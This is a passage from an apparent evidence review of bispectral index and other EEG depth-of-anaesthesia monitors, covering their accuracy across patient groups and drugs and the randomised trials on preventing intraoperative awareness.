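*The ability of bispectral index to detect intra‐operative wakefulness during isoflurane/air anaesthesia* (Russell, 2013) tested BIS this way in 34 women having major gynaecological surgery. Russell adjusted the isoflurane to keep BIS between 55 and 60, and played taped commands to move a hand. Eleven women responded, 32 times in all. BIS indicated consciousness 17 of those times, a sensitivity of 53%. It also indicated consciousness 660 times when there was no response, a specificity of 69%.

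Those figures imply about 2,130 checks without a response, so the women responded at roughly 1.5% of all checks. The chance of a response was 2.5% when BIS indicated consciousness and 1.0% when it did not. Knowing the reading would hardly have helped an anaesthetist predict whether a woman would respond.

This is a harsh test, because Russell was holding the score just under the usual limit, where small fluctuations would push it over. Other results from the study are harder to explain this way. The median BIS at the moment of a response was 60, but values ranged from 36 to 83, and women who responded more than once did so at different values. When the women opened their eyes after surgery, their median BIS was 77, although they had been conscious enough to follow a command at around 60. By then they had less isoflurane in their breath and perhaps more muscle activity, both of which would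 raise the score.

Russell's other 2013 study used intravenous anaesthesia with the same BIS target. Sixteen of 22 patients responded, at a median BIS of 61, and two of the 22 remembered something afterwards. These results appear in *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018), the meta-analysis that produced the 34.8% response rate for connected consciousness. It includes four studies that used a monitor to guide the anaesthetic and tested patients throughout surgery, and Russell ran all but the first.

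| Year | Index and target | Anaesthetic during surgery | Patients who responded | Patients who remembered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | BIS 60–70 | Intravenous | 37 of 56 | 9 |
| 2006 | Narcotrend, stage C0 | Intravenous | 12 of 12 | 4 |
| 2013 | BIS 55–60 | Isoflurane | 11 of 34 | 0 |
| 2013 | BIS 55–60 | Intravenous | 16 of 22 | 2 |

Linassi and colleagues compared these four groups with 17 groups whose anaesthetists did not use a monitor. The pooled response rate from ten minutes after induction to the end of surgery was 57% with a monitor and 19% without. They concluded that monitor-guided anaesthesia seems less likely to prevent connected consciousness.

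A simpler explanation is that all three BIS studies aimed for the top of the recommended range or higher. In the isoflurane study, the women were getting about 0.3 MAC when they responded, less than half the commonly advised minimum of 0.7. Across the meta-analysis, the response rate was also higher with intravenous anaesthesia than with gas (48% against 18%), and three of the four monitored groups received intravenous anaesthesia. Only seven of the 22 studies were randomised. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against monitors in general, but it shows the danger of giving very little drug because BIS is still near 60.

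A lower BIS target helps but doesn't guarantee unconsciousness. In another study in the meta-analysis, anaesthetists aimed for 40 to 60, and 7 of 51 patients still responded as the airway device went in.

### Responses in routine practice

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), a study led by Robert Sanders, tested patients in conditions closer to ordinary care. Anaesthetists at six hospitals anaesthetised 260 adults as they usually would, and researchers asked the patients to squeeze a hand after the breathing tube went in. Twelve did, which gives the 4.6% rate that Chen and colleagues list, and five of the twelve squeezed again to signal pain.

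After intubation, depth monitor readings averaged 52 in the responders and 43 in everyone else, with a standard deviation of 16 in both groups. If the readings in each group were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and roughly seven in ten responders would have a reading below 60. Both estimates are very rough because there were so few responders.

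Half of the responders showed signs of a stress response, compared with 2.4% of the others. That is a larger contrast than the monitors gave, which is surprising because anaesthetists have a low opinion of such signs. Still, half of the conscious patients showed no outward sign of stress.

*Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (Gaskell, Hight and colleagues, 2017) examined the raw EEGs of 90 of these patients, six of whom had responded. Many anaesthetists take strong alpha waves combined with strong, slow delta waves over the forehead as a sign of unconsciousness. The researchers decided in advance that a single responder with this pattern would refute the idea. They found three. All three had responded immediately after intubation, and their EEGs resembled those of non-responders at the same hospitals. The other three, at a third hospital, did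 not have the pattern. They had received ketamine and less anaesthetic gas. The researchers also calculated several depth indices from the recordings, and none reliably separated the responders from the rest.

Brown, Purdon and colleagues (2018), in *Using EEG markers to make inferences about anaesthetic-induced altered states of arousal*, rejected the broader conclusion, arguing that Gaskell's own data contradict the statement that no EEG measure, including the alpha-delta pattern, tracked the responses. They also pointed out that the data came from a mix of hospitals.

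Both sides can be partly right. The three counterexamples show that the pattern does not guarantee unconsciousness, but not that it is uninformative. Half of the responders lacked the pattern, which is some reason to think it carries information, but six responders, split between hospitals that used different drugs, are too few to measure how much. A sign that lowers the odds of consciousness is worth an anaesthetist's attention even if it can't rule consciousness out.

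### What counts as a miss

Whether BIS failed in these patients depends on what it is meant to detect. In Russell's isoflurane study, it missed 15 of the 32 responses to commands, but no patient remembered the commands or the surgery. If BIS is only meant to detect awareness that patients later remember, it missed nobody, and all 677 readings that indicated consciousness were false alarms.

A reasonable argument for counting only what patients remember is that reviewers have found no evidence of psychological harm from responses that patients forget. The responses may also come from something short of normal consciousness. Pandit (2013), in *Isolated forearm*, proposed a separate state, "dysanaesthesia", to account for them. If he is right, a middling score in a patient who squeezes a hand might be accurate, because the patient is neither awake nor fully anaesthetised.

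However, five of the twelve responders in Sanders's study signalled pain. Pain during an operation is bad for the patient even if they don't remember it later. Many anaesthetics, including propofol, impair memory, so an interview after surgery can't show what the patient experienced during it. *General Anesthesia*, a review of anaesthesia and consciousness research, adds that some experiences may leave implicit memories, which can affect patients who don't consciously remember the experience.

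A later study provides some evidence that the squeezes involve understanding. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reported on 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. After intubation, 37 (11%) responded to the command. The researchers also read out nonsense statements as a control. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. So most of these selective responses fit with comprehension, but a few may have been chance movements or reactions to a voice. One patient clearly recalled the surgery, and none recalled the commands.

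A failure to respond doesn't prove that someone is unconscious either. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* reports an experiment in which 39 healthy men were given propofol or dexmedetomidine, a sedative, until they stopped responding, then were woken and interviewed immediately. Most described dreams or other inner experiences from while they were unresponsive. Few anaesthetists would say an anaesthetic had failed because the patient had a pleasant dream, but a monitor meant to measure consciousness itself would have to register that dream.

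The hand squeeze is the better standard for an alarm, because an anaesthetist wants to know whether the patient can feel the operation while there is still time to give more drug, and recall can only be measured afterwards. Recall is more useful for estimating lasting psychological harm. If a manufacturer recommends a range of 40 to 60 without naming the outcome, anaesthetists have to guess whether the range is meant to prevent awareness during the operation or memory of it later.

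Most of this dispute does not apply to the paralysed volunteers, because they answered questions at the time and described the experience afterwards. A BIS of 44 in one of them is a miss by any standard, so a score in the recommended range cannot prove that a patient is unconscious. Ten volunteers cannot show how often this happens in ordinary surgery. Finding out would require a forearm test and a depth monitor on thousands of routine patients throughout their operations, whereas Sanders's team tested 260 patients for a few minutes each.

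## Accuracy across ages, illnesses and drugs

Surgical patients vary more than the paralysed volunteers in age, illness and medication, and each of these can change the score even when the depth of anaesthesia stays the same.

The developers of BIS fitted it to EEGs from about 1,000 people with normal brain function (Gipson, 2015, *Bispectral analysis for intra-operative monitoring of the neurologically impaired*). SedLine's developers used 176 recordings from patients on propofol, anaesthetic gases or nitrous oxide (Lersch, Zingg and colleagues, 2023, *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie*). *Permutation entropy is not an age-independent parameter for EEG-based anesthesia monitoring* describes the commercial indices as "one-size-fits-all" for adults, because their formulas use no information about the patient or the drug. A BIS of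 50 therefore means that the patient's EEG has the features that corresponded to a score of 50 in the development data. The formula gives the same score even if those features have another cause, such as old age.

A score can be shifted for a whole group, so that everyone in it scores the same number of points too high or too low, whether awake or unconscious. This is only a calibration error, and moving the group's threshold by the same number of points corrects it.

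A score can also stop tracking the patient's state. If aware and unconscious patients in a group have the same distribution of scores, the AUROC is 0.5, and moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. Many real cases fall between these extremes, with the two distributions closer together but still distinct. A new threshold then helps, but the monitor still performs worse than it did in the development data. An activation probe fitted to one kind of text could fail in the same ways on another.

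### Cerebral palsy and dementia

Children with cerebral palsy provide the clearest example of a shift. Gipson describes a study that compared 20 children who had severe cerebral palsy with 21 who did not. Those with cerebral palsy scored 5.2 points lower when sedated, 4.8 points lower on 1% sevoflurane and 5.7 points lower on waking. The gap was nearly the same at both ends of the scale, so a threshold about 5 points lower should correct it. *A Comparison of Bispectral Index and Entropy During Sevoflurane Anesthesia Induction* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2019) also reports lower BIS values in children with cerebral palsy at the highest sevoflurane concentration tested, although both groups' scores fell steadily as the dose rose.

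Gipson contrasts this with a study of 80 people with intellectual disabilities, in which BIS did not differ between mild, moderate, severe and profound disability at any of eight stages of anaesthesia. But that study compared disabled patients only with one another, so it would have missed a shift that affected all of them equally.

A downward shift in scores is dangerous because the alarm can miss a patient who is waking. A child whose score would otherwise reach 63 on waking might reach only 58, and an alarm set at 60 would not sound.

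Dementia also lowers the score. Gipson reports a study in which awake scores averaged 89.1 in 36 patients with dementia and 94.7 in 36 people of the same age without it. Nobody in that study received an anaesthetic, so it can't show whether the gap persists when patients are unconscious.

In *Effect of baseline cognitive impairment on association between predicted propofol effect site*, Sieber, Neufeld and colleagues studied patients sedated with propofol while having hip fractures repaired under spinal anaesthesia. The predicted propofol level in the brain correlated with BIS at −0.72 overall (negative because more drug means a lower score), but at −0.58 in patients with a dementia rating of 1 or more. The correlation with an observer's rating of alertness weakened much less, from −0.81 overall to −0.78 in the dementia group. The drug apparently sedated these patients about as predictably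 as it did the others, but BIS tracked the effect less closely. If so, a new threshold would fix only part of the problem. But the published p-value implies that the dementia group had only about 20 patients, so chance could explain the weaker correlation.

### Older adults

Older people have smaller brain waves, especially the slow and alpha waves that propofol normally strengthens. Both main ratios that Connor found in the BIS code divide the power of fast waves by power at lower frequencies. When the slower waves shrink, the ratios rise, and an unconscious older patient can look lightly anaesthetised.

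Biggs, Boncompte and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of age on electroencephalogram measures of anesthesia hypnosis*, measured this effect in 30 patients. They infused propofol slowly and checked every 30 seconds whether the patient still responded to a voice, gentle shaking or a touch on the eyelashes. When patients stopped responding, BIS averaged 59.2 (standard deviation 12.6) in those under 65 and 76.9 (standard deviation 15.5) in older patients. Estimated propofol levels in the brain were similar in the two groups, but the older patients' total EEG power was about a sixth of the younger patients'.

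We can use these figures to estimate how one alarm threshold would perform in both groups. The estimate assumes that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, that a patient's score is about the same just before and just after they stop responding, and that the alarm sounds above 60. A score of 60 or less is a miss if the patient still responds, and a score above 60 is a false alarm if they have stopped. In the younger group, 60 is 0.06 standard deviations above the average, so about 53% of patients score 60 or less. In the older group, 60 is 1.09 standard deviations below the average, so about 14% of patients score 60 or less.

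| Group and threshold | Misses just before responses stop | False alarms just after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65, alarm above 60 | 53% | 47% |
| Over 65, alarm above 60 | 14% | 86% |
| Over 65, alarm above 78 | 53% | 47% |

With one threshold for everybody, most of the misses are in younger patients and most of the false alarms are in older ones. Raising the older patients' threshold by 18 points gives both groups the same balance. It does nothing about the spread within each group, which is why about half the readings are still wrong. (The error rates are this high because the example takes the score at the very edge of consciousness. Patients in the middle of an operation are usually well below it.)

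The higher threshold could also be unsafe, because Biggs and colleagues measured patients as they lost consciousness, and an alarm has to catch patients who are regaining it. *Age influences on Propofol estimated brain concentration and entropy during maintenance* reports Entropy monitor readings taken during surgery and when consciousness returned. During surgery, the median State Entropy was 50 in patients aged 65 or over and 45 in younger ones. When consciousness returned, the age groups did not differ significantly. If BIS behaves the same way, an older patient who wakes during surgery will reach about the same score as a younger one, and an alarm set at 78 may sound late or not at all.

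The size of the age effect varies widely between studies. In *Age influences*, State Entropy during surgery rose by 0.31 points per year of age, or about 19 points over 60 years. Ebensperger, Kreuzer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices*, analysed the records of 14,770 adults in Munich and found a rise of 0.045 points per year, or about 3 points over 60 years. Lighter anaesthesia did not explain the rise, because the older patients received slightly more gas relative to the normal requirement for their age. The effect may have been smaller in Munich because the anaesthetists saw the index and adjusted the dose, which would hide part of the difference.

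The Entropy monitor calculates burst suppression separately from State Entropy. In the same records, Ebensperger and colleagues looked for times when State Entropy was between 40 and 60, nominally adequate anaesthesia, while the monitor detected at least three seconds of suppressed EEG per minute. According to their fitted line, this contradiction lasted about 20 seconds per operation in 40-year-olds and two minutes in 80-year-olds. State Entropy separated periods with any burst suppression from periods with none at an AUROC of 0.76.

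Those times are probably underestimates, because commercial devices commonly underreport burst suppression, as Berger-Estilita and colleagues acknowledge. For BIS, the error also affects the main score. Under the A-2000's rule, an EEG that is flat 60% of the time should score 20. If the monitor detects suppression only 45% of the time, the rule does not apply, and the score can be anywhere from 20 to 40. Biggs and colleagues cite a study in which older patients kept at a BIS of 40 to 60 were up to ten times as likely as younger ones to be in burst suppression. An anaesthetist who gives an 80-year-old more drug to bring a high score into range may cause an overdose.

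A better formula might avoid the age effect. Biggs and colleagues proposed permutation entropy, which measures how varied the short up-and-down patterns in the EEG are, because its values were almost identical in their two age groups. *Permutation entropy is not an age-independent parameter* disputes this.

### Infants and children

The commercial indices generally follow the depth of anaesthesia in adults and older children, but are unreliable in infants under one year old. Kumar, Skowno and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative electroencephalogram and machine learning to predict expired sevoflurane concentration in infants*, attribute this unreliability to the immature brain, in which nerve fibres are still gaining insulation and forming connections. Ricci and Colosimo (2025), in *Analysis of BIS and Patient State Index in Children Undergoing General Anesthesia*, note that alpha waves over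 the forehead first appear after the fourth month of life and are strongest at about age seven. A formula fitted to adults relies on patterns that a young infant's brain can't yet produce, so changing the threshold won't make the index reliable for young infants.

A working index for infants would be valuable. Kumar and colleagues cite a study at 15 hospitals in which 59% of infants under three months old had a completely flat EEG at some point during surgery, which suggests that many received too much anaesthetic. They used recordings from 42 of those infants to train programs that estimate the sevoflurane concentration from the EEG. Gas monitors already measure that concentration directly, so the work is only a step towards an infant index.

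Older children's scores also vary with age, but the variation is hard to interpret. In *Variation of bispectral index in children aged 1–12 years under propofol anesthesia* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave 157 children the same dose of propofol per kilogram. A minute after the injection began, BIS averaged 49 in children up to five years old and 35 in those over five. They advised smaller doses for the older children to keep BIS from falling below 40.

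That advice assumes that BIS means the same thing at both ages. The study could not test this because nobody recorded how deeply asleep the children were. The younger children may have needed more propofol and been more lightly anaesthetised, or both groups may have been at the same depth but had different BIS readings.

Observational comparisons can show that two groups have different scores at the same dose, and a very large one, like the Munich study, can estimate the difference precisely. But most can't show which group's score is wrong, because that requires checking the patients' state independently, as Biggs and colleagues did by testing for responses. Most also can't show whether the error harms patients, since the anaesthetist may notice it and ignore the monitor.

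### Unusual, injured and cooled brains

Some healthy people have a naturally low-voltage EEG, in which no brain wave is larger than about 20 microvolts. *Unreasonably Low Bispectral Index Values* describes a volunteer with this inherited trait whose BIS was 40 while he was fully awake. A second session three days later gave similar readings. Some of his waves may have been small enough for the monitor to count as suppression, which under the A-2000's rules would hold the score at 40 or below.

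Low-voltage EEGs occur in 5 to 10% of people and aren't linked to brain disease. Gipson concludes that BIS can't distinguish awareness from anaesthesia in these patients, but one volunteer is too little evidence for such a broad claim. If everyone with the trait scored 40 when awake, anaesthetists would see that reading in at least one patient in 20 before giving any drug, and the problem would be well known. Most people with the trait probably score higher than this volunteer did.

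Epileptic seizures can raise or lower the BIS score. Gipson collected three case reports. One patient's BIS fell to 63 during a seizure while the patient was still conscious. Another, unconscious in a prolonged seizure, had a BIS of 93, which dropped to 23 once doctors controlled the seizure. The third patient's BIS fell from 40 to 20 and recovered every five minutes, for hours, until someone looked at the raw EEG and found epileptic activity. No fixed correction to the score would work in all three cases. Between seizures, BIS seemed to work about as well in these patients as in anyone else.

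Brain injury, like anaesthetic drugs, can lower a patient's BIS score, which is why doctors have studied BIS as a guide to prognosis after cardiac arrest, for instance in *Prognostic evaluation of bispectral index in patients following cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2013). If such a patient later needs surgery, the anaesthetist can't tell from the score alone how much of the reduction comes from the injury and how much from the drug.

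Surgeons often cool patients on a heart-lung machine, and cooling lowers BIS by about 1.1 points per degree Celsius. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals*, report median scores of 41 in cooled patients and 49 in warm ones. The lower score may describe the brain correctly, since cold slows the brain and can eventually stop its electrical activity. But it may still mislead an anaesthetist who takes it as a measure of the drug's effect. A dose that seems ample in a cold patient could be too small once the patient is warm again.

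BIS can also stay nearly constant while the EEG changes. In one study that Bao and colleagues review, BIS barely changed late in bypass (36.0 and 35.1), while the brain waves slowed markedly, with the spectral edge frequency falling from 14.6 to 10.6 Hz. Lersch and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary anaesthesia, where the indices usually level off once a patient has lost consciousness. Large changes in dose then barely affect them until burst suppression begins.

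### Drugs that break the pattern

Propofol and the common anaesthetic gases strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, and slow the EEG as the dose rises. The indices depend on this slowing. Ketamine works mainly by blocking NMDA receptors, through which brain cells excite one another, and tends to increase fast waves. A patient given ketamine on top of propofol is more deeply anaesthetised but can have a higher score.

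Lersch and colleagues describe a 51-year-old man whose Narcotrend index fell below 20 after he received propofol and an opioid. A dose of ketamine then raised it above 60, although he was still adequately anaesthetised. An anaesthetist who trusted the number would have given more drug. But one who expects ketamine to raise the score may dismiss a rise caused by the patient waking. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because the same rise can occur when anaesthesia is getting deeper or lighter.

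Nitrous oxide and xenon also block NMDA receptors. Adding nitrous oxide usually changes BIS little, even though patients then need less of the other anaesthetics. Xenon visibly sedated the volunteer with the low-voltage EEG but raised his BIS. His EEG was unusual to begin with, so his case is weak evidence on its own, but the mechanism predicts the same result.

Dexmedetomidine can cause the opposite error. This sedative quietens a brainstem centre that keeps people awake, and the EEG then resembles natural sleep, with prominent slow waves. BIS may fall into the range for surgery even though the patient would wake if spoken to or touched. The sleeping child whose EEG Connor used to test his emulator had low scores for much the same reason.

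Remimazolam, a newer sedative, strengthens GABA as propofol does but tends to give higher scores. In *Comparison of Remimazolam and Propofol for Sedation in Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) pooled three trials with 350 patients and found that BIS averaged 5.0 points higher with remimazolam. The trials' results varied so much that a hospital switching from propofol to remimazolam can't be sure whether scores will rise or fall. The prediction interval, the range in which the difference in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −10.6 to 21.0.

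Muscle activity may explain part of the difference. In *Comparative analysis of the effect of electromyogram to bispectral index*, Xin, Ma and colleagues (2023) randomised 28 patients having bowel polyps removed and found higher BIS and stronger forehead muscle signals with remimazolam. BIS rose and fell with the muscle signal in that group (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the propofol group (−0.22). If muscle is the cause, the difference should shrink in patients who receive a muscle relaxant. Or some patients on remimazolam may really have been more lightly sedated. In two of the trials that Kim, Choi and colleagues pooled, patients on remimazolam were 2.7 times as likely to move.

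Even a small difference in scores between drugs matters near a threshold. In an earlier trial by Xin's group, patients at the same observed level of sedation had an average BIS of 58.7 on propofol and 64.6 on remimazolam, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.3. If the scores were normally distributed, an alarm set to sound above 60 would sound for about 36% of the propofol patients and 98% of the remimazolam patients.

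### Can anaesthetists correct for the error?

Berger-Estilita and colleagues think critics hold the indices to an unfair standard. A heart rate of 90 may be too high, too low or just right, depending on the patient, and nobody rejects heart monitors for that reason. They argue that anaesthetists interpret every reading in context, and that no monitor has one range that guarantees a given state in all patients on all drugs.

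Overlap alone is no reason to discard a monitor. But before acting on a depth index, the anaesthetist must judge how far the patient's age, illness and drugs have shifted it, which requires knowing the direction and size of each error. A heart rate of 90 needs no such correction because it means 90 beats a minute in any patient, so the only uncertainty is what to do about it.

Gas dosing shows what a usable correction looks like. People need less anaesthetic as they age, and Ebensperger and colleagues used a standard formula for this, in which $\text{MAC}_{40}$ is the value at age 40:

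$$\text{MAC}_{\text{age}} = \text{MAC}_{40} \times 10^{-0.00269(\text{age}-40)}$$

At age 80, the result is 78% of the value at 40. The depth indices have no such age adjustment built in, and the evidence for one is poor. From Biggs and colleagues' figures, the 95% confidence interval for the age difference in BIS is about 7 to 28 points. In an 80-year-old with dementia, age raises the score and dementia lowers it, and adding ketamine would raise it again. None of these studies measured such combinations. Duarte and Saraiva point out in *When the Bispectral Index (BIS) Can Give False Results* that the manufacturer has changed the BIS formula several times, so corrections may also go out of date.

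Gipson suggests recording the score before anaesthesia and then watching how far it falls. This should work for children with cerebral palsy, whose scores differ from other children's by about the same amount at every stage, and it would at least identify a patient who scores 40 while awake. The baseline score can't reveal an error that a drug will cause later. It may not help with old age either, if the difference between age groups largely disappears when patients are awake.

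Berger-Estilita and colleagues recommend looking at the EEG waveform, which can expose some errors that no correction would fix. In the patient whose BIS fell every five minutes, the waveform revealed that seizures were the cause, but only after hours had passed.

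## Randomised trials to prevent awareness

A score that is wrong for some groups of patients might still protect most patients from awareness. To test this, researchers randomly assign patients to BIS monitoring or another form of care, then count how many in each group remember being awake during surgery.

Random assignment matters here because the observational studies disagreed. *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"* (Mashour, Tremper and Avidan, 2009) describes one in which 2 of 4,945 patients with BIS monitoring (0.04%) were aware, compared with 0.18% of 7,826 patients in an earlier study without brain monitors. In a large American study, awareness was no less common among monitored patients, but the hospitals had no shared rules for using the score.

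Researchers have since completed five large trials. BIS monitoring reduced awareness compared with routine care in two of them, and did no better than an alarm based on anaesthetic dose in the other three.

### BIS against routine care

Between 2000 and 2002, B-Aware recruited adults at high risk of awareness and analysed 2,463 of them. All were due to receive muscle relaxants, and nearly half were having heart surgery. Anaesthetists put a BIS sensor on every patient's forehead but switched the monitor on only in the BIS group, where they adjusted the drugs to keep the score between 40 and 60. The monitor was an A-2000, the model that Connor later took apart. The other group received the anaesthetist's usual care. Interviewers questioned patients up to three times over 30 days, and a committee of three anaesthetists classified each report. Neither the interviewers nor the committee knew which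 group a patient was in.

Two of the 1,225 patients in the BIS group were aware, against 11 of the 1,238 under routine care, an 82% reduction in risk (95% confidence interval 17 to 98%). At that rate, anaesthetists would have to monitor 138 high-risk patients to prevent one case, at a cost of about $2,200. Aspect lent equipment and gave some unrestricted funding, but had no role in the design or analysis.

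Zhang and colleagues (2011) also compared BIS with routine care, in 5,228 Chinese patients having fully intravenous anaesthesia. Four of 2,919 patients in the BIS group were aware, compared with 15 of 2,309 in the control group, a reduction of about 79%. Intravenous anaesthesia gives no end-tidal reading of the drug, so anaesthetists have more to gain from a brain monitor. But if the researchers meant to assign equal numbers to each group, the gap of 610 patients is far too large to be chance, and one group may have lost more patients than the other for a reason connected with the results.

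It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the score. Anaesthetists in B-Aware's BIS group had to record the score every five minutes for the first hour and every ten minutes after that. Avidan, Palanca and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial* that this task may have made them more alert to awareness in general. The control group had no such task. Alex Evers, who worked on the next trial, put the objection more bluntly in WashU's *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness*: "The first study was like having a control group that got no treatment."

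### BIS against a dose alarm

The B-Unaware trial, reported in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index* (Avidan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 2,000 high-risk patients, who all received anaesthetic gas. Both groups had a protocol. Anaesthetists aimed for a BIS of 40 to 60 in one group and an end-tidal gas concentration of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC in the other. An audible alarm warned them when a patient left the target range.

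Two patients in each group had definite awareness, out of 967 with BIS and 974 with the gas alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 0.6 percentage points in favour of BIS to 0.6 points against it. B-Aware's reduction of 0.74 points lies outside that range, so BIS probably does not add that much to a gas alarm. It could still add a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

To narrow the range, the same researchers ran a trial three times as large, BAG-RECALL, at hospitals in St Louis, Chicago and Manitoba. The BIS alarm sounded below 40 or above 60, and the gas alarm below 0.7 or above 1.3 MAC, adjusted for age. Anaesthetists in the gas group could not see the BIS, while those in the BIS group could see the gas concentration but had no alarm on it. A sign on every anaesthesia machine reminded staff to check the relevant number and consider whether the patient might be awake.

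Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011) planned to test only whether BIS was better than the gas alarm at preventing awareness. *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* reports more cases of awareness with BIS (7 among 2,861 patients) than with the gas alarm (2 among 2,852). This doesn't establish that BIS is worse. If the two methods worked equally well, nine cases would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

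The patients in these trials were all at high risk or having intravenous anaesthesia, whereas the Michigan Awareness Control Study covered surgical patients in general. Its researchers randomised operating rooms instead of individual patients. A computer read the monitors and paged the anaesthetist when the BIS score rose above 60 in one group of rooms, or when the dose fell below 0.5 MAC in the other. Each page gave the reading, followed by "please check vaporizers and intravenous lines". After two pages, the anaesthetist could suspend the alerts for 30 minutes by entering a reason.

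Because some patients received intravenous drugs, the computer had to convert different anaesthetics into one dose. Its basic formula was:

$$\text{Dose} = \frac{\text{sevoflurane}}{2} + \frac{\text{isoflurane}}{1.2} + \frac{\text{desflurane}}{6} + \frac{\text{nitrous oxide}}{105} + \frac{\text{propofol}}{150}$$

The gases are measured as percentages of the exhaled breath, and propofol as an infusion rate in micrograms per kilogram per minute. A patient breathing out 0.5% sevoflurane while receiving propofol at 30 would have a dose of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, before any adjustment for age. The computer would send a page unless the anaesthetist had recorded an extra injection of certain drugs in the past ten minutes.

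The formula's gas figures are more trustworthy than its propofol figure, because the gas figures come from a sensor and the propofol figure is the rate staff entered in the record. If the propofol tube came loose, the calculated dose would stay the same and the computer would not send a page, although a brain monitor might detect the problem.

Mashour, Shanks and Tremper (2012), in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population*, report no detectable difference in awareness between alerts based on BIS and alerts based on anaesthetic dose. The BIS group had 8 definite cases among 9,460 patients, and the dose group had 11 among 9,376. They planned for about 30,000 patients but stopped early, after an interim analysis, because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit from BIS.

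| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Aware with BIS | Aware in comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-Aware (2004) | High risk | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2011) | Intravenous anaesthesia | Routine care | 4 of 2,919 | 15 of 2,309 |
| B-Unaware (2008) | High risk, gas only | Alarm below 0.7 MAC | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | High risk, gas only | Alarm below 0.7 MAC | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |
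| Michigan (2012) | Unselected | Alert below 0.5 MAC | 8 of 9,460 | 11 of 9,376 |

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that BIS performed about equally well in every trial, while the comparison groups received very different care. Across the three trials in high-risk patients, the awareness rate was about 0.2% with BIS (11 of 5,053), 0.9% under routine care and 0.1% with a gas alarm. The trials took place in different hospitals and years, so comparisons between them aren't randomised. But the gap between the two control groups is large, and a monitor could easily prevent more awareness than routine care without preventing more than a gas alarm.

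The doses also suggest that patients in the later trials, whichever alarm they had, were more deeply anaesthetised than B-Aware's routine-care patients, which left fewer cases for BIS to prevent. Among the B-Aware routine-care patients who received gas, the median concentration was 0.61 MAC, or roughly 0.68 after adjusting for their average age of about 58. About half of them were therefore below the level that would have set off an alarm in the later trials, though some also received nitrous oxide, which would add to the dose. In B-Unaware, the average was 0.82 MAC in the gas group and 0.81 in the BIS group.

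After the Michigan trial ended, its researchers also compared BIS alerts with no alerts. Technical problems had stopped the system from recording a score for about a third of the BIS group, so those patients had neither BIS nor dose alerts. Definite or possible awareness was 4.7 times as common in these patients as in those whose BIS alerts worked (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1). The patients without alerts weren't randomised to that group, so the rooms or operations where recording failed may have differed in other ways. The result still fits with B-Aware's, because BIS again looked better than no alert but not notably better than a dose alarm.

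The fairer comparison depends on the decision a hospital faces. If its anaesthetists would not otherwise use gas alarms, B-Aware estimates what they would gain from BIS. But the gas sensor is already in the breathing circuit, and setting an alarm on it costs nothing. Avidan and colleagues argue that a brain monitor should have to beat the best simple alternative, which is reasonable for a hospital thinking of buying one. The argument is less convincing for intravenous anaesthesia, where the alternative is much weaker. The three trials with a dose alarm do not settle that case, because two excluded intravenous anaesthesia and the third relied partly on the recorded infusion rate.

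The cost of preventing a case also depends on how common awareness is. For the Michigan trial, the researchers assumed that BIS would reduce awareness from 0.15% to 0.04% in ordinary patients. Even if that were right, anaesthetists would have to monitor about 909 patients to prevent one case. At B-Aware's price of $16 per patient, that would cost about $14,500, more than six times the figure for high-risk patients.

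Systematic reviews can obscure the role of the comparison group. In *Anaesthetic interventions for prevention of awareness during surgery*, Messina, Wang and colleagues (2016) reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They pooled nine trials with 34,744 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.62), where 1 means no difference and a lower figure favours the monitor. For definite awareness in the five large BIS trials, the odds ratio was 0.60 (0.13 to 2.75), which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a serious harm. They rated the certainty of the main result as low because the trials' results differed and there were few cases of awareness.

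Messina and colleagues described every control group as having "standard clinical and electronic monitoring", whether or not it had a dose alarm, so their average combines two different comparisons. A later Cochrane review, from 2019, separated them. The odds ratio for awareness with BIS was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60) compared with clinical signs and 1.13 (0.56 to 2.26) compared with end-tidal gas monitoring. Both results had low certainty, but the difference between them matches what the individual trials suggest.

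### A handful of cases

B-Aware involved almost 2,500 patients, but its main result depends on 13. If BIS made no difference, each of those 13 patients would have been about equally likely to be in either group, like 13 tosses of a coin. The 13 can be divided so that the BIS group gets none of them in 1 way, one of them in 13 ways and two of them in 78 ways. Doubling the total, to include results just as uneven in the other direction, gives the p-value:

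$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 13 + 78}{2^{13}} = 0.022$$

One more case in the BIS group would have made the split 3 to 11 and raised the p-value to 0.057, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Many readers would then have called the trial negative, although the evidence would have been only slightly weaker. Zhang's result is more robust, since it would have taken about four more cases in the BIS group to raise its p-value above 0.05.

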